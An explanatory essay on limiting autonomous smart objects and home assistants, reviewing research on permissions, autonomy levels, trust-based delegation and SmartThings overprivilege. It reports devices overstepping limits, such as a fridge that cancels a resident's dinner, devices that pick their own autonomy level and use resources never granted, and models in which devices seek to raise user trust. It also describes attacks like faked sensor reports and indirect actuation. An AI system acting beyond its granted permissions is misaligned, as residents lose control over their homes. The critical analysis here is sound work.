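# Limiting the power of autonomous smart objects as they become more capable

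## What smart objects are and what it means to empower them

A smart object is a physical device with sensors or actuators, a network connection and software that makes some decisions. An actuator changes something in the physical world, as when a motor turns a bolt or a relay starts a burner, and engineers call this change actuation. Door locks, thermostats, cameras, cars and household robots can all be smart objects, and so can a light bulb with a radio and one or two rules to follow. The network over which these devices exchange data and commands is usually called the Internet of Things (IoT).

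*Smart Objects as Building Blocks for the Internet of Things* (Kortuem, Kawsar and colleagues, 2010) gives an early definition that came out of industrial work. It contrasts smart objects with RFID tags, the small radio labels used to identify and track things. A tag leaves the processing to the infrastructure around it, whereas a smart object carries part of the application's logic and can interpret its own sensor readings. The group fitted sensors and radios to work objects such as chemical drums and road-mending tools. Some tools logged their own use, so that a rental firm could charge by use instead of by length of contract. Others also held rules, such as the legal limits on exposure to vibration, and alerted workers who exceeded them. The most elaborate design held a model of the whole job and guided workers through it. Kortuem and colleagues wrote that such objects "act on their own",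 but these did little more than record, warn and advise the workers, who still operated the tools.

Smart objects run in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and the effect of each action shows up in the next round of sensing. *Smart technologies* (Hildebrandt, 2020) treats this pairing of perception and action as the most crucial aspect of agency and illustrates it with household devices. A water tap does nothing until someone opens it. An ordinary thermostat triggers the heating when the temperature meets a threshold, which gives it a minimal kind of agency, but Hildebrandt would not call it smart because it learns nothing from the people who set it. A smart thermostat adapts to a profile of them. A definition that requires only "some decisions" is looser than Hildebrandt's, since comparing a number with a threshold is already a kind of decision. One practical reason to keep the looser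 definition is that an update can switch a connected thermostat from a fixed rule to a learned profile without any change to the hardware.

Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec, two computer scientists at the University of Leicester, describe the loop in more detail in *Autonomous and self controlling smart objects for the future internet*. As long as the object has goals pending, its controller observes the properties it must monitor, writes the readings into a store called the knowledge base, and applies its rules to choose activities. For each action, it then looks for a service that can perform it and calls that service. In a heating system, for example, the thermostat might read 17 degrees and store the number. This matches a rule about cold rooms, so the controller finds and calls the boiler's heating service, and the burner lights. The service may be on a different device, so a loop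 that begins in one object can end in another.

### One household

A house might contain a lamp, a boiler with a thermostat, a front-door lock, a porch camera, a fridge, and an assistant built on a language model. The assistant, housed in a kitchen speaker, takes spoken requests and passes commands to the other devices. It has hardly any actuators of its own and acts almost entirely through those devices, so it is either the weakest device in the house or the strongest, depending on which commands they accept from it.

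People who talk of "empowering" smart objects tend to mean several things at once. *Norm-based and Commitment-driven Agentification of the Internet of Things* (Boukadi, Faci and colleagues, 2019) aims to "empower things" so that they become proactive, and the phrase covers both new functions and the freedom to use them unprompted. It helps to separate these meanings. Capability is what a device can do, whether or not anyone allows it. Permission is what a device or program is allowed to do. Autonomy is what a device does without asking a person first.

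The front-door lock shows why the difference matters. Suppose it has a motor that can draw back the bolt, but its settings allow the door to be opened only with the key. The lock has the capability to open the door but lacks permission. The residents may well think of it as an ordinary lock, yet anyone who can edit one line of its configuration can open the door. Now suppose the settings let the motor run once the owner approves a request sent to their phone. The lock has permission to open the door but no autonomy in doing so. Finally, suppose the lock draws its bolt whenever a resident's phone comes near. The motor is the same in all three cases. The first change was to a setting, and the second removed the need for a person to approve each opening.

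A device can also have the capability and autonomy to do something without having permission to do it. Boukadi and colleagues described a case in which street cameras help find a missing child by contacting other cameras. They noted that a camera with this freedom might zoom in further than authorised and capture the faces of people who had not agreed to it.

Capability, permission and autonomy also call for different remedies. Taking out the motor removes a capability, editing the settings removes a permission, and adding a confirmation step removes autonomy. All three come in degrees. One scheme for devices defines five levels of autonomy, and information theorists use "empowerment", measured in bits, to describe how much an agent can bring about.

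The best-known rule for permissions is least privilege, which holds that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. A thermostat's program needs to read the temperature and turn on the boiler, so any permission over the front door's lock is overprivilege. The rule doesn't cover whether a permitted action should wait for a person's approval, so a house could follow it fully and still have a door that opens without anyone's approval. It is also much easier to apply to a thermostat than to the kitchen assistant, whose task is roughly whatever the residents ask for.

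### Decisions, actions, data and contacts

A household that sets up a smart object hands over some mix of decisions, physical actions, data, and contacts with other machines. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019), a review of the ethical problems that connected devices raise, gives examples of all four.

Decisions and actions are easy to confuse because one usually follows the other. Loke imagines a smart door in a burning building. It can open to let someone through, but the smoke that comes in with them may harm the people on the other side. Motorised doors already open routinely, but letting a door choose between one person's safety and another's is new. A household could reasonably let the door open on its own in general but leave that choice to a person, if one is there to make it.

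Even a light bulb's data can be sensitive. Loke points out that data from a connected bulb could indicate when someone is home, and encryption does not entirely fix this, because an observer can infer private activities from the rate of network traffic and unencrypted packet headers. An object's contacts, meaning whom it communicates with, can matter even more. Loke describes an experiment in which researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute flew a drone to within 100 metres of a building, exploited a weakness in the protocol that connects to the light bulbs inside, and made the bulbs flash SOS. The bulbs had no dangerous actions to take or difficult decisions to make, but they were vulnerable because of whom they accepted commands from.

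The four also combine. A stored picture from the porch camera is only data, but if the assistant may use it to judge who is at the door and may also command the lock, the picture becomes part of a decision to let someone in. Someone who checked the camera and the lock separately would miss this.

### Who has a say

Hildebrandt describes smart technologies as digital technologies of control, and holds that the most important question is whose control they facilitate. A device's principals are the parties with a say over it. The boiler's principals include the owner, who chose it and set it up; the other resident, who may be colder than the owner and has no login; the maker, which writes and can change the software; the platform, which carries the commands; and the regulator, which decides what anyone may sell.

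These parties often want different things from the same device. Hildebrandt observes that a smart thermostat's adjustments may suit the people in the house or those who profit from the data about them. Interests can also conflict within a family. Loke mentions parents who insist on tracking a child for safety, which takes away some of the child's privacy. Saying that "the user is in control" of a shared device is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which user controls which of the four grants.

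### The engineers' case for more initiative

Through the 2010s, much engineering research treated smart objects as too passive. Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec argued that most platforms reduced objects to "data feeders" that gathered raw readings and sent them to powerful remote machines, which ran all the logic. Neither the object nor its owner had information about how the remote machines handled the data or who finally received it, and the object depended on one platform. Weak hardware had once justified this arrangement, but they thought the justification was weakening as devices gained processing power.

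Their alternative keeps control on the object and uses cloud services under its direction. In effect, the device that takes a sensor reading owns it. Each object applies an access policy to its data and services with three settings: private, for the object alone; public, for any object or application; and specific, for a list of authorised addresses. Another object's search returns a restricted service only if the provider has already granted access, and only the provider can change the restriction. This coarse permission system answers part of the privacy complaint, but it doesn't give the object full control over its decisions. Reasoning takes a lot of computation, so the component that chooses what to do works mainly as a proxy and delegates most of its decision-making to the cloud.

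A later design by Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec, in *Towards a software framework for the autonomous internet of things*, partly closes that gap by requiring the object to do at least minimal reasoning itself, even if its decisions are not the best possible. They treat autonomy as dependent on sensing, actuating and reasoning, and an object is more autonomous when it performs these functions itself instead of relying on other systems for them. Their example is a microwave oven that, instead of running for a preset time, adjusts its heat when it senses the temperature and appearance of the meal or detects smoke, which it could do even with the network down.

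In the two papers, "autonomy" means independence both from human users and from other objects and platforms, but an object can have one kind without the other. A lock that works through an internet outage but opens only when a resident presses a button is independent of the platform but not of the person. A lock that opens unprompted on instructions from the maker's server is independent of the person but not of the platform. Much of the argument's appeal comes from independence from platforms, which might return control over data and tasks to the household. That does not imply that an oven or a lock should act without the household's approval. The evidence that households would benefit is also thin, since each paper relies on a prototype and a worked case, which show little more than feasibility.

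Boukadi and colleagues took initiative further, to objects that seek out peers and form temporary groups, and added rules. A norm states what an object may or must do, and a commitment turns the norm into something a monitor can check. In the missing-child case, one norm requires approval to screen a camera's records, and the matching commitment is to get that approval before screening any. Other norms govern how objects interact, such as a ban on publicly exchanging the child's family name. Objects can also recommend each other. The score for how well one object complements another is the share of its recommendations of that object that the engineer accepted, so seven acceptances out of ten give 0.7.

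These rules are enforced through monitoring, followed by sanctions that might lower the offending device's credibility and reputation. This could work tolerably well for objects that cooperate over months. But by the time the monitor detects that the camera has zoomed in too far, the faces have already been recorded, and lowering a lock's reputation after it lets in a burglar doesn't prevent that burglary. The rules therefore seem best suited to actions that can be undone.

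### The ethicists' warnings

While engineers were asking for objects that take more initiative, European ethics advisers were worrying about how such objects would affect people. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, said in a February 2012 opinion that it expected the Internet of Things to change "radically" the relationship between humans and interconnected autonomous objects. *Agency in the Internet of Things* (Guimarães Pereira, Benessia and Curvelo, 2013), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, opens by quoting that opinion and tries to work out what the change might be.

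Guimarães Pereira and colleagues argue that connected objects are so small, numerous and quiet that people stop noticing them, then the exchanges between them, and finally the fact that something is acting for them. People therefore delegate without deciding to. The paper adds that an artefact acts on the user's behalf when it is noticed, but on its developers' worldviews and interests when it is not. This last claim is too strong, because a thermostat runs the same software whether or not anyone is looking at it. A weaker claim, that attention changes the chance of somebody objecting, is probably sound.

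Asking people for consent more often would not obviously help. The same report warns of "consent fatigue": an ordinary user may not have time to answer every request, and children, elderly people and people with special needs would find it even harder. If the owner of the lock that waits for approval by phone approves the fortieth request of the week without reading it, the lock has gained most of the autonomy it is formally denied. The report also raises the concern that people would lose the skills that devices took over and depend more on experts and tools.

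These were forecasts, and Guimarães Pereira and colleagues acknowledged that they had to rely on analogies with other technologies because the field lacked experiments. Their own empirical exercise drew on people attending two IoT conferences, hardly any of whom questioned that everything would end up connected. By 2019 Loke could cite toys, cameras and cars that had actually been hacked, and argued that the growing autonomy of devices made the ethical concerns worse. But some of his most relevant cases were still hypothetical, such as a robot that makes a decision for its owner without full consent or before the owner can intervene. The European Group on Ethics had meanwhile grown warier of the term "autonomous". Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* refers to "so-called 'autonomous' technologies" and calls the existing efforts to deal with them a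 patchwork.

The two camps agree about data more than they appear to, since both object to information leaving the house for unknown recipients. They disagree about whether moving decisions into the device gives control back to the residents. That seems to depend on whether the residents can read and change the particular device's rules, and whether its maker can change them remotely. A boiler that makes every decision locally no longer fits the data-feeder model, but if only its maker can edit its rules, the residents have gained no control.

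A connected device's capabilities can also change over time. One of the remedies Loke reviews is "enveloping", which means fitting the surroundings to the machine so that it meets only situations it can handle, as the waterproof box of a dishwasher does. Loke would extend the idea to networks by fixing in advance where a device stores and shares its data, though he concedes that this may be restrictive and that its success is unproven. An envelope is designed for a device as it is today, and Loke notes that a software update may oblige developers to validate the device again. In the second Leicester design, deploying a new service on the object adds a capability. The controller loop in the first design includes a check for changed capabilities but lists none for changed permissions.

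An update may let the front-door lock recognise faces or take orders from the assistant, without anyone touching the door. If the lock was safe only because it could not do these things, it is no longer safe after the update. A setting that forbids remote opening may or may not cover an order from the assistant in the kitchen, and approval requests on the owner's phone protect the house only as long as the owner reads them. The question is which limits keep working when the device improves.

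## How much a device may decide without asking

A household can limit a smart object by deciding what the object may do without asking. *A Theoretical Model for the Human-IoT Systems Interaction* (Sapienza and Falcone, 2019) divides a device's possible tasks into five levels of autonomy and proposes a rule for moving between them. An earlier journal article, *On the Users' Acceptance of IoT Systems* (Falcone and Sapienza, 2018), describes the same model and reports more of the results.

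### Five levels for a fridge

Sapienza and Falcone's running example is a fridge. At level 0 it only keeps food cold and cannot identify what it contains. At level 1 it can pass on information, such as its current temperature. At level 2 it can act alone, so if one product needs to stay below 5 degrees and another above 7, the fridge selects the setting. At level 3 it can act with other devices. If the house is too hot for the fridge to get cold enough, it can send the heating system a request to turn the temperature down. Level 4 is "over-help", which goes beyond anything the user requested. For example, the fridge detects from a resident's temperature that they have a fever, cancels their dinner with friends and books a medical examination. They concede that such interaction "may be too pervasive".

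The scale ranks tasks by how much initiative the device takes, not by how much damage it could do. A front-door lock that unlocks when a resident's phone comes near acts alone, so it is at level 2, with the fridge that adjusts its own temperature. A lamp that comes on when the porch camera detects movement cooperates with another device, so it ranks above the lock.

One reason for going past level 1 comes from Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). They argue that people delegate not only to save effort, but also because they often lack the local knowledge, expertise or speed to do the job themselves. A resident at work doesn't know how warm the fridge is, and the food may spoil if the fridge has to wait for an answer. The paper also warns that the more an agent solves problems for itself, the less obedient it is,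 and the more likely the result is to differ from what the person expected.

### Help that nobody asked for

Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish several kinds of help that the fridge example does not separate. Literal help does exactly what the person delegated. Overhelp does more without changing the person's plan. Critical help achieves the result the person wanted in a different way. Hyper-critical help serves a goal or interest that the person had not considered, and in doing so drops the original task or part of its result.

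By these definitions, a fridge that lists missing groceries and also suggests a recipe is overhelping, and the resident can ignore the recipe. The fridge that cancels dinner is closer to hyper-critical help, because it overrides a plan the resident had already made to serve their interest in health. Calling both "over-help" hides the more troubling part of level 4.

The 1999 paper gives two broad reasons why a person might object. The help may damage their goals, either because the agent changed one part of a plan without knowing the rest or because it misjudged what its action would achieve. Or the agent may have exceeded its role. The resident might agree that they have a fever and still think that a fridge should not interfere with their diary. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of these conflicts to end quickly, since the agent is trying to help and people usually want some initiative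 from a collaborator. Their expectation is more plausible for a human assistant, who can find out about the dinner first, than for a kitchen appliance.

*Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) reports an experiment in which a robot offered 84 people two virtual museum tours, in random order. One tour matched the artistic preferences they had given, and the other departed from them as a form of critical help. On a five-point scale, people rated the quality of the visit higher when the robot departed from their request (3.52 against 3.17), but they were less satisfied with its choice given the tastes they had expressed (3.48 against 3.82). So people can enjoy the result of a device's initiative and still be less satisfied with its decision. The differences are about a third of a point, and a disappointing museum tour does little harm, so the experiment is very weak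 evidence of how people would react if a device cancelled a dinner or opened a door.

### How a device earns autonomy

In the Rome model, the user has a trust value between 0 and 1 for each level, and no level can have a higher value than the one below it. When the user accepts a task, trust at that level rises by a fixed increment, and trust at the next level rises by half as much. When the user interrupts a task, trust at that level falls by a fixed penalty, the next level loses half the penalty, and the level above that loses a quarter. In the simulations, the increment is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.1, on the grounds that trust is harder to gain than to lose.

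The user accepts a task outright if trust at the task's level is above 0.6 and blocks it if trust is below 0.3. Between those values, the user asks the device to explain what it is doing and then accepts or refuses.

A separate efficiency score records how well the device performs at each level. It starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a success and falls by 0.1 after a failure, with no effect on other levels. The user checks this score against the same two thresholds. The device estimates both scores and attempts a task only if their average at that level is above 0.5. After an interruption for too much autonomy, the average must temporarily be above 0.75.

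Suppose a resident starts with the model's values for a "normal" user, and everything the fridge does up to the cancelled dinner goes well.

| Event | Level 2 (acts alone) | Level 3 (acts with others) | Level 4 (over-help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Resident accepts five temperature changes | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Resident accepts eleven requests to the heating system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
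| Resident stops the fridge from cancelling dinner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| Resident accepts four more requests to the heating system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

Trust in level 3 passes 0.6 before the fridge first contacts the heating system. Trust in over-help more than doubles before the fridge has tried any, reaching 0.525, just enough for a first attempt. The resident's objection to the cancelled dinner lowers trust by 0.1, and four requests about room temperature restore it, though none of them shows whether the fridge should be cancelling dinners.

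### What the simulations found

Each simulation ran one user with ten devices for 1,000 rounds, and the published figures are averages over 100 repetitions. The user could be cautious, normal or open-minded, and these types differed only in their starting trust values. A cautious user began with no trust in over-help. The researchers also varied how often the user accepted a device's explanation, from never to always.

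When the devices made no mistakes, every kind of user eventually reached a trust of 1 at every level. After 250 rounds, cautious users who always accepted explanations had a trust of 0.998 in over-help, while those who never accepted them had 0.57. By the end of the run this difference had disappeared, and even users who turned down every explanation let the devices do everything.

This result comes from the formulas, in which accepted tasks at level 3 keep raising trust in level 4 until it passes 0.6 and the user no longer asks for explanations. Sapienza and Falcone acknowledge that their model doesn't limit a user's confidence in a device that performs well, and that some real people may have such limits. For example, the model can't represent a resident who is happy with the fridge but never wants it to touch their diary. They also had no real data on users.

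In other runs, devices made errors at rates rising from 0% at level 0 to 20% at level 4. Cautious users ended with an efficiency score of about 0.78 for over-help, and their trust in the device's autonomy still reached 0.92 to 0.94. Trust fell short of 1 because some devices made enough mistakes in a row at one level for the user to block them there.

*On the Users' Acceptance of IoT Systems* also tested an error rate of 50% at a single level. When the faults were at level 0, as with a broken sensor, efficiency at that level fell to 0.28 and the higher levels were unaffected. When the faults were at level 3, trust in over-help reached only about 0.2 among cautious users but about 0.69 among open-minded users. This difference came mostly from the open-minded users' higher starting values, since neither group had much experience of over-help.

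### What the trust score misses

The autonomy score is based on whether the resident accepts a task, so trust in the device's autonomy rises by 0.05 even if the device then does the task wrong. In the run with 50% errors at level 3, users' trust in the devices' autonomy at that level ended at about 0.98, while the efficiency score ended at 0.29.

Besides measuring trust, Sapienza and Falcone's model is meant to find the limit of what a user will accept and to push the user to accept more. Each simulated device has two goals: to serve the user, and to raise the user's trust so that it can operate with more autonomy. Sapienza and Falcone want users to accept more because people don't benefit from technology they refuse to use. They also cite research in which users lost trust in autonomous systems after losing all control over decisions, which is a reason to increase autonomy gradually. But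 a device that is trying to raise the user's trust is a poor judge of whether it deserves more trust.

That leaves the efficiency score to stop bad devices. It catches frequent mistakes, and it can block one level without disabling the basic functions below it. But every failure lowers the score by the same amount, however serious it is. With a gain of 0.05 per success and a loss of 0.1 per failure, the score rises on average as long as the device fails less than one time in three, whether the device is a lamp that comes on at the wrong moment or a lock that opens for a stranger.

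Ten successful openings raise a new lock's score from 0.5 to the maximum. If the lock then lets in a burglar, its score drops to 0.9, and two more normal openings restore it. The simulated user would be certain to refuse the next opening only after seven failures in a row. The simulated user also checks the outcome of every accepted task, whereas a real resident may be asleep and never learn that the door opened.

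A designer could fix some of this by scoring each action separately and basing the penalty on the harm, so that one wrong opening would reduce the lock's score to zero. But the penalty would still come after the break-in, as does the loss of reputation in Boukadi and colleagues' scheme. However the designer sets the penalties, a good record over a few weeks is weak evidence that a device won't make a rare and serious error.

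### When the device picks its own level

Falcone and Sapienza (2022), in *The role of decisional autonomy in User-IoT systems interaction*, went on to study devices that change their own level of autonomy. In their terms, a device's autonomy of execution is the level at which the user tells it to work, and its autonomy of decision is its freedom to depart from that level. They also redefined the levels by the resources a task needs. A device that needs another agent's help is now at level 0 or 1, and one that can do the job with resources to spare is at level 4. Cooperation with other devices ranked near the top in the 2019 paper but ranks near the bottom in this one, so the level numbers in the two papers are not comparable.

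In the restricted version, a device changes level only if it expects to succeed less than half the time at the level it was given. In the permissive version, it also changes level whenever it has built up enough autonomy of decision. In both versions, the device multiplies the expected gain in performance by the estimated chance that the user will accept the change, and picks the level with the highest product. Performance rose by an average of 9.37% in the restricted version and 13.52% in the permissive one. Users' ratings of the devices' trustworthiness at level 4 fell by 4.13% and 9.51% respectively, because devices avoided the levels where they did badly and so never improved their ratings there.

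The later model improves on the earlier one by making a device's freedom to decide depend on how well it performed when it used that freedom. But it still measures performance as success or failure, regardless of harm, and assumes that devices are always well disposed towards the user. It also does not clearly separate autonomy from permission. Autonomy of execution includes the resources that the user has authorised, so a device that changes its own level of autonomy may use resources it was never given. A thermostat told to rely on its own sensor could start using the porch camera to see who is home. This might improve its performance, but the resident should decide separately whether to allow it.

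### Asking when a mistake would be costly

A different approach considers how bad a mistake would be. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out the basic calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

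Horvitz assigns a value to each outcome, such as acting when the user wanted it or acting when they didn't, and weights these values by their probabilities. The program picks the option with the highest expected value. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks the user between the two, and acts above the upper one. Both thresholds can change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the probability must be higher before the program acts.

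The upper threshold becomes a simple rule if a correct action costs nothing and asking always costs the same and always gets the right answer. Let p be the probability that the action is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. The device should act alone only if

(1 − p) × H < c.

Suppose a lamp coming on at the wrong moment does one unit of harm, and asking the user a question does 0.2. A lamp that is right 95% of the time has an expected harm of 0.05 per action, so it should act without asking, as should any lamp that is right more than 80% of the time. If wrongly opening the front door does 500 units of harm, the lock needs to be right more than 99.96% of the time to act without asking. At 95%, its expected harm would be 25 per opening, or 125 times the harm of asking. The lock and the fridge's thermostat end up with very different rules, although both are at level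 2 on the Rome scale.

Suppose a courier is at the door and missing the parcel would be a loss of 2. The lock should ask the owner only if there is more than a 10% chance that they want the door opened. Below this lower threshold, it should stay shut without asking.

This is a better rule for serious actions than counting acceptances, but it depends on numbers that are hard to get. Horvitz's probability is about what the user wants, but a lock can also fail because it misidentifies a face or misreads a signal, and p has to cover all of these. A household also can't easily check a claim that the lock is right 99.96% of the time. To be 95% confident of it from experience alone, the residents would need about 7,500 openings in a row without an error, which would take about two years at ten openings a day. The maker could supply more cases through testing, provided they resemble what happens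 at this door.

The harm figure of 500 is also a judgement. A lock that just meets the 99.96% standard and opens ten times a day will open wrongly about one and a half times a year. Most households would find that unacceptable, which suggests that 500 is far too low, or that averaging harm over many openings is the wrong way to treat a break-in. It also matters who chooses the figure. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or the thresholds themselves, whereas a lock's maker may have its own reasons to keep questions to a minimum.

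Finally, the rule assumes that people read the question. If the owner catches only half of the lock's mistakes when asked, asking prevents only half of the harm, and the required accuracy falls from 99.96% to 99.92%. The less carefully the owner answers, the more the lock may do alone under the formula. The formula still compares asking with acting alone correctly, but both options have become worse. A household in this position should have the lock ask fewer and clearer questions, or disable remote opening.

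### Scales for AI agents

The kitchen assistant's autonomy is harder to classify than the lock's, because the assistant can take on almost any request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for such software, defined by the role left to the user. Suppose a resident asks the assistant to get the house ready for guests. As an operator, the resident makes the plan and gives each command. As a collaborator, they share the work and can take over any part of it. As a consultant, they give preferences while the assistant leads. As an approver, they hear from it only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. As an observer, they can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

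Scales like this go back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea machines remotely, as noted in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five new levels. The labels are easy to mix up. The scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, uses "consultant" for an AI that speaks only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the user of an agent that is in charge of the work.

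The larger disagreement is over what determines autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy as AI becomes more capable, and in the Rome model autonomy grows as the user accepts more. Feng and colleagues treat it as a choice by the developer, who can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step. This is the most useful of the three views for a household, because it means an assistant can improve without acting more independently. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and issue a new certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change.

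The proposed test fits this view less well. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent did well enough. The least help it needed would determine its level. This is closer to a measure of the agent's capability than of what its designer has decided to allow, since an assistant that can open the door by itself perhaps should still have to ask first.

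Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and how an agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts their levels, helps a little with the second question by separating approval from reversibility. The designer decides whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A resident who wrongly approves a thermostat change can reverse it, but if they wrongly approve unlocking the door for a stranger, the stranger may be inside before they can lock it again.

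## What a device may do in the physical world

Besides deciding when a device must ask, a household can decide which actions a device or program may perform at all. If a program can't open the front door, nobody has to answer its requests to open it. Smart-home platforms set these limits with permission systems. In *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2019) describe the usual arrangement, in which the platform's servers check that an automation program has permission before passing its command to the device. How well this protects a household depends on how finely the platform divides permissions.

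### The battery monitor and the lock

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) analyzed the permission system of Samsung's SmartThings platform. Outside developers wrote small programs for the platform, called SmartApps, which ran on the company's servers. Each physical device also had a device handler on those servers, which translated an app's commands into signals for the device.

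SmartThings called its unit of permission a "capability", a different sense of the word from the one used so far. Each capability was a bundle of commands, which change something, and attributes, which report something. The lock capability had two commands, lock and unlock, and one attribute that reported whether the door was locked. The battery capability had no commands and one attribute, the level of charge.

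A developer listed the bundles that an app needed. When a resident installed the app, the platform searched the home for devices that supported each bundle and listed them for the resident to choose from. The screen showed the devices' names but not the bundles that the app had requested. Once the resident chose a device, the app received every bundle that the device's handler supported, including those the developer had not listed.

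Suppose a resident installed an app that warned them when batteries ran low. The app requested only the battery bundle. The front-door lock ran on batteries, so it appeared in the app's list of devices, and the resident selected it. But the standard handler for such a lock supported seven bundles, and the platform gave the app access to all of them. The app could now unlock the door and create new entry codes. An honest developer could not decline this extra access, because the platform granted it along with the device.

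Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 SmartThings users about an app like this. Seventeen were interested in installing it, and 20 would have let it monitor the door lock. Only three realised that it could send the door's entry codes to somebody else. The sample was small, and the participants were enthusiasts who probably understood the platform better than most customers. Six of the 22 said a faulty app or rule had already caused them a security problem.

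### How many apps had too much

To find out how common the problem was, the researchers downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 SmartApps then available, along with 132 device handlers. Their static analysis tool, which examined the code without running it, listed the commands and attributes each app used and compared them with those the app could have used. The official documentation was incomplete, so they first had to query the platform's compiler for the full contents of all 64 bundles. They found 93 commands, only 66 of which were documented.

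The researchers measured two kinds of overprivilege. The first affected 276 apps (55%), which didn't use everything in the bundles they had requested. One app that locked the door automatically needed only the lock command but also received unlock. The second affected 213 apps (just under 43%), which received whole bundles they had neither requested nor used, as the battery monitor did. An app could fall into both groups. The second count depends on which devices a household owns, and it is a minimum because the researchers assumed the handlers with the fewest bundles.

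An earlier study of 940 Android apps, which Fernandes and colleagues cite, found that about a third had more permissions than they needed and attributed much of this to developers' confusion. On SmartThings, most of the excess came from the platform's design, so better training for developers would not have removed it.

However, these percentages are a poor measure of danger. An app that could needlessly turn off a lamp counts as much as one that could needlessly open a door, and an unused attribute counts as much as an unused command.

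A further 68 apps used commands or attributes from bundles that they hadn't requested. Their purposes were harmless. One app slowly brightened the bedroom lights to wake people up, and changed their colour if the bulbs allowed it. Another played music when a door opened, and used access it hadn't requested to switch the player on. If its developer had requested that access, the resident would have seen two identical screens asking them to choose the player. Fernandes and colleagues worried that apps like these would make the flaw harder to fix, since a platform that tightened its permissions would break products that people liked.

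### Why locking and unlocking don't belong together

Fernandes and colleagues proposed grouping commands by risk instead of by function. Grouping by function makes sense to a programmer, but it can bundle commands with different risks, such as lock and unlock. An app that locks the door at the wrong moment may shut a resident out, while one that unlocks it may let in a burglar. Similarly, switching an oven off by mistake leaves dinner uncooked, but switching it on may start a fire.

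Ranking commands by risk is difficult because the risk depends on the device and the circumstances. Switching something off is harmless for a lamp but serious for a burglar alarm. Turning off the boiler is normally the safe choice, but in an empty house during a hard frost it could burst the pipes. Locking the door, rather than unlocking it, is the dangerous command if the house is on fire and the people inside can't open it by hand. The researchers suggested surveying users, manufacturers and platforms to rank the commands. Such a ranking would be right in most cases but would still need exceptions for particular homes.

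But smaller bundles can leave residents with more to set up. Fernandes and colleagues compared SmartThings with its competitors of the time and found that Apple's HomeKit gave an app access either to every device in the home or to none. AllJoyn allowed separate access rules for each interface of a device, but residents had to set them whenever they installed an app. Few people would do this carefully for something as simple as a lamp. None of the systems they examined grouped commands by risk.

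A sensible compromise would be to split only the bundles whose commands differ greatly in risk. Residents could then approve all of a lamp app's commands at once, while the platform would require separate approval for opening doors, switching on ovens and silencing alarms.

### What became of the findings

The figures are historical and describe SmartThings in July 2015. The researchers reported the flaws to the company that December. In April 2016 its security team replied that staff were now reviewing both new and published apps, and that it would keep working to limit each app to the access it needed. It planned to enforce this "using administrative means", meaning reviewers and documentation. Review can catch a malicious app, but it leaves a legitimate battery monitor with access to the lock, which an attacker could use after taking over the app.

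A year later, *Security Implications of Permission Models in Smart-Home Application Frameworks* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) still described SmartThings apps as automatically overprivileged. The 2019 review by Zhou and colleagues lists both kinds of excess among the "logic bugs" of smart-home platforms, meaning faults in the design rather than the code.

### Opening a door by way of a lamp

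Even a program with exactly the right permissions can cause an action it isn't allowed to perform if it triggers another program that is allowed to. This can be called indirect actuation.

Fernandes and colleagues introduce SmartThings with a short sample app that unlocks a door when a chosen switch turns on and locks it when the switch turns off. If a household installs a similar app that unlocks the front door when the hall lamp comes on, any program allowed to turn on the lamp can also unlock the door. A resident who checks that program's permissions will see the lamp listed but not the door.

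In another of the study's demonstrations, an alarm app was allowed to sound a siren if the carbon monoxide detector went off. A second app, with no permission over either device, could fake a report from the detector, and the alarm app would sound the siren, as it was designed to. SmartThings did not control which programs could issue such reports, and the alarm app couldn't check where a report came from. Security researchers call a program in the alarm app's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of a program that has none.

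Letting apps verify the source of a report would stop the false alarm but wouldn't help with the lamp, which really did come on. To catch that case, a platform has to follow the household's rules from one device to the next and work out everything a command could set off. Permission to turn on the hall lamp would then count as permission to open the door for as long as a rule linked the two, and the platform could warn the resident when they created that rule.

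Zhou and colleagues put unexpected chains of this kind in a separate category with four types, including conflicting rules and events that arrive in an unlucky order. These can cause problems even when nobody is attacking the house.

One device can also affect another through the physical world, where the platform can't detect the connection. A program with permission only to switch on an electric heater can warm a bedroom until the thermostat there turns off the boiler, and the other bedrooms go cold. No message passes between the heater and the boiler, so the permission system has no command to check. A platform could catch this only if somebody specified which devices heat the same room.

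### An assistant has no fixed job

Permission systems for apps assume that a program has a fixed purpose. A battery monitor reads batteries, so its permissions can be judged against that task when it is installed. But the kitchen assistant's task changes with every request. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that least privilege must then be worked out again for each task, from a sentence in ordinary language.

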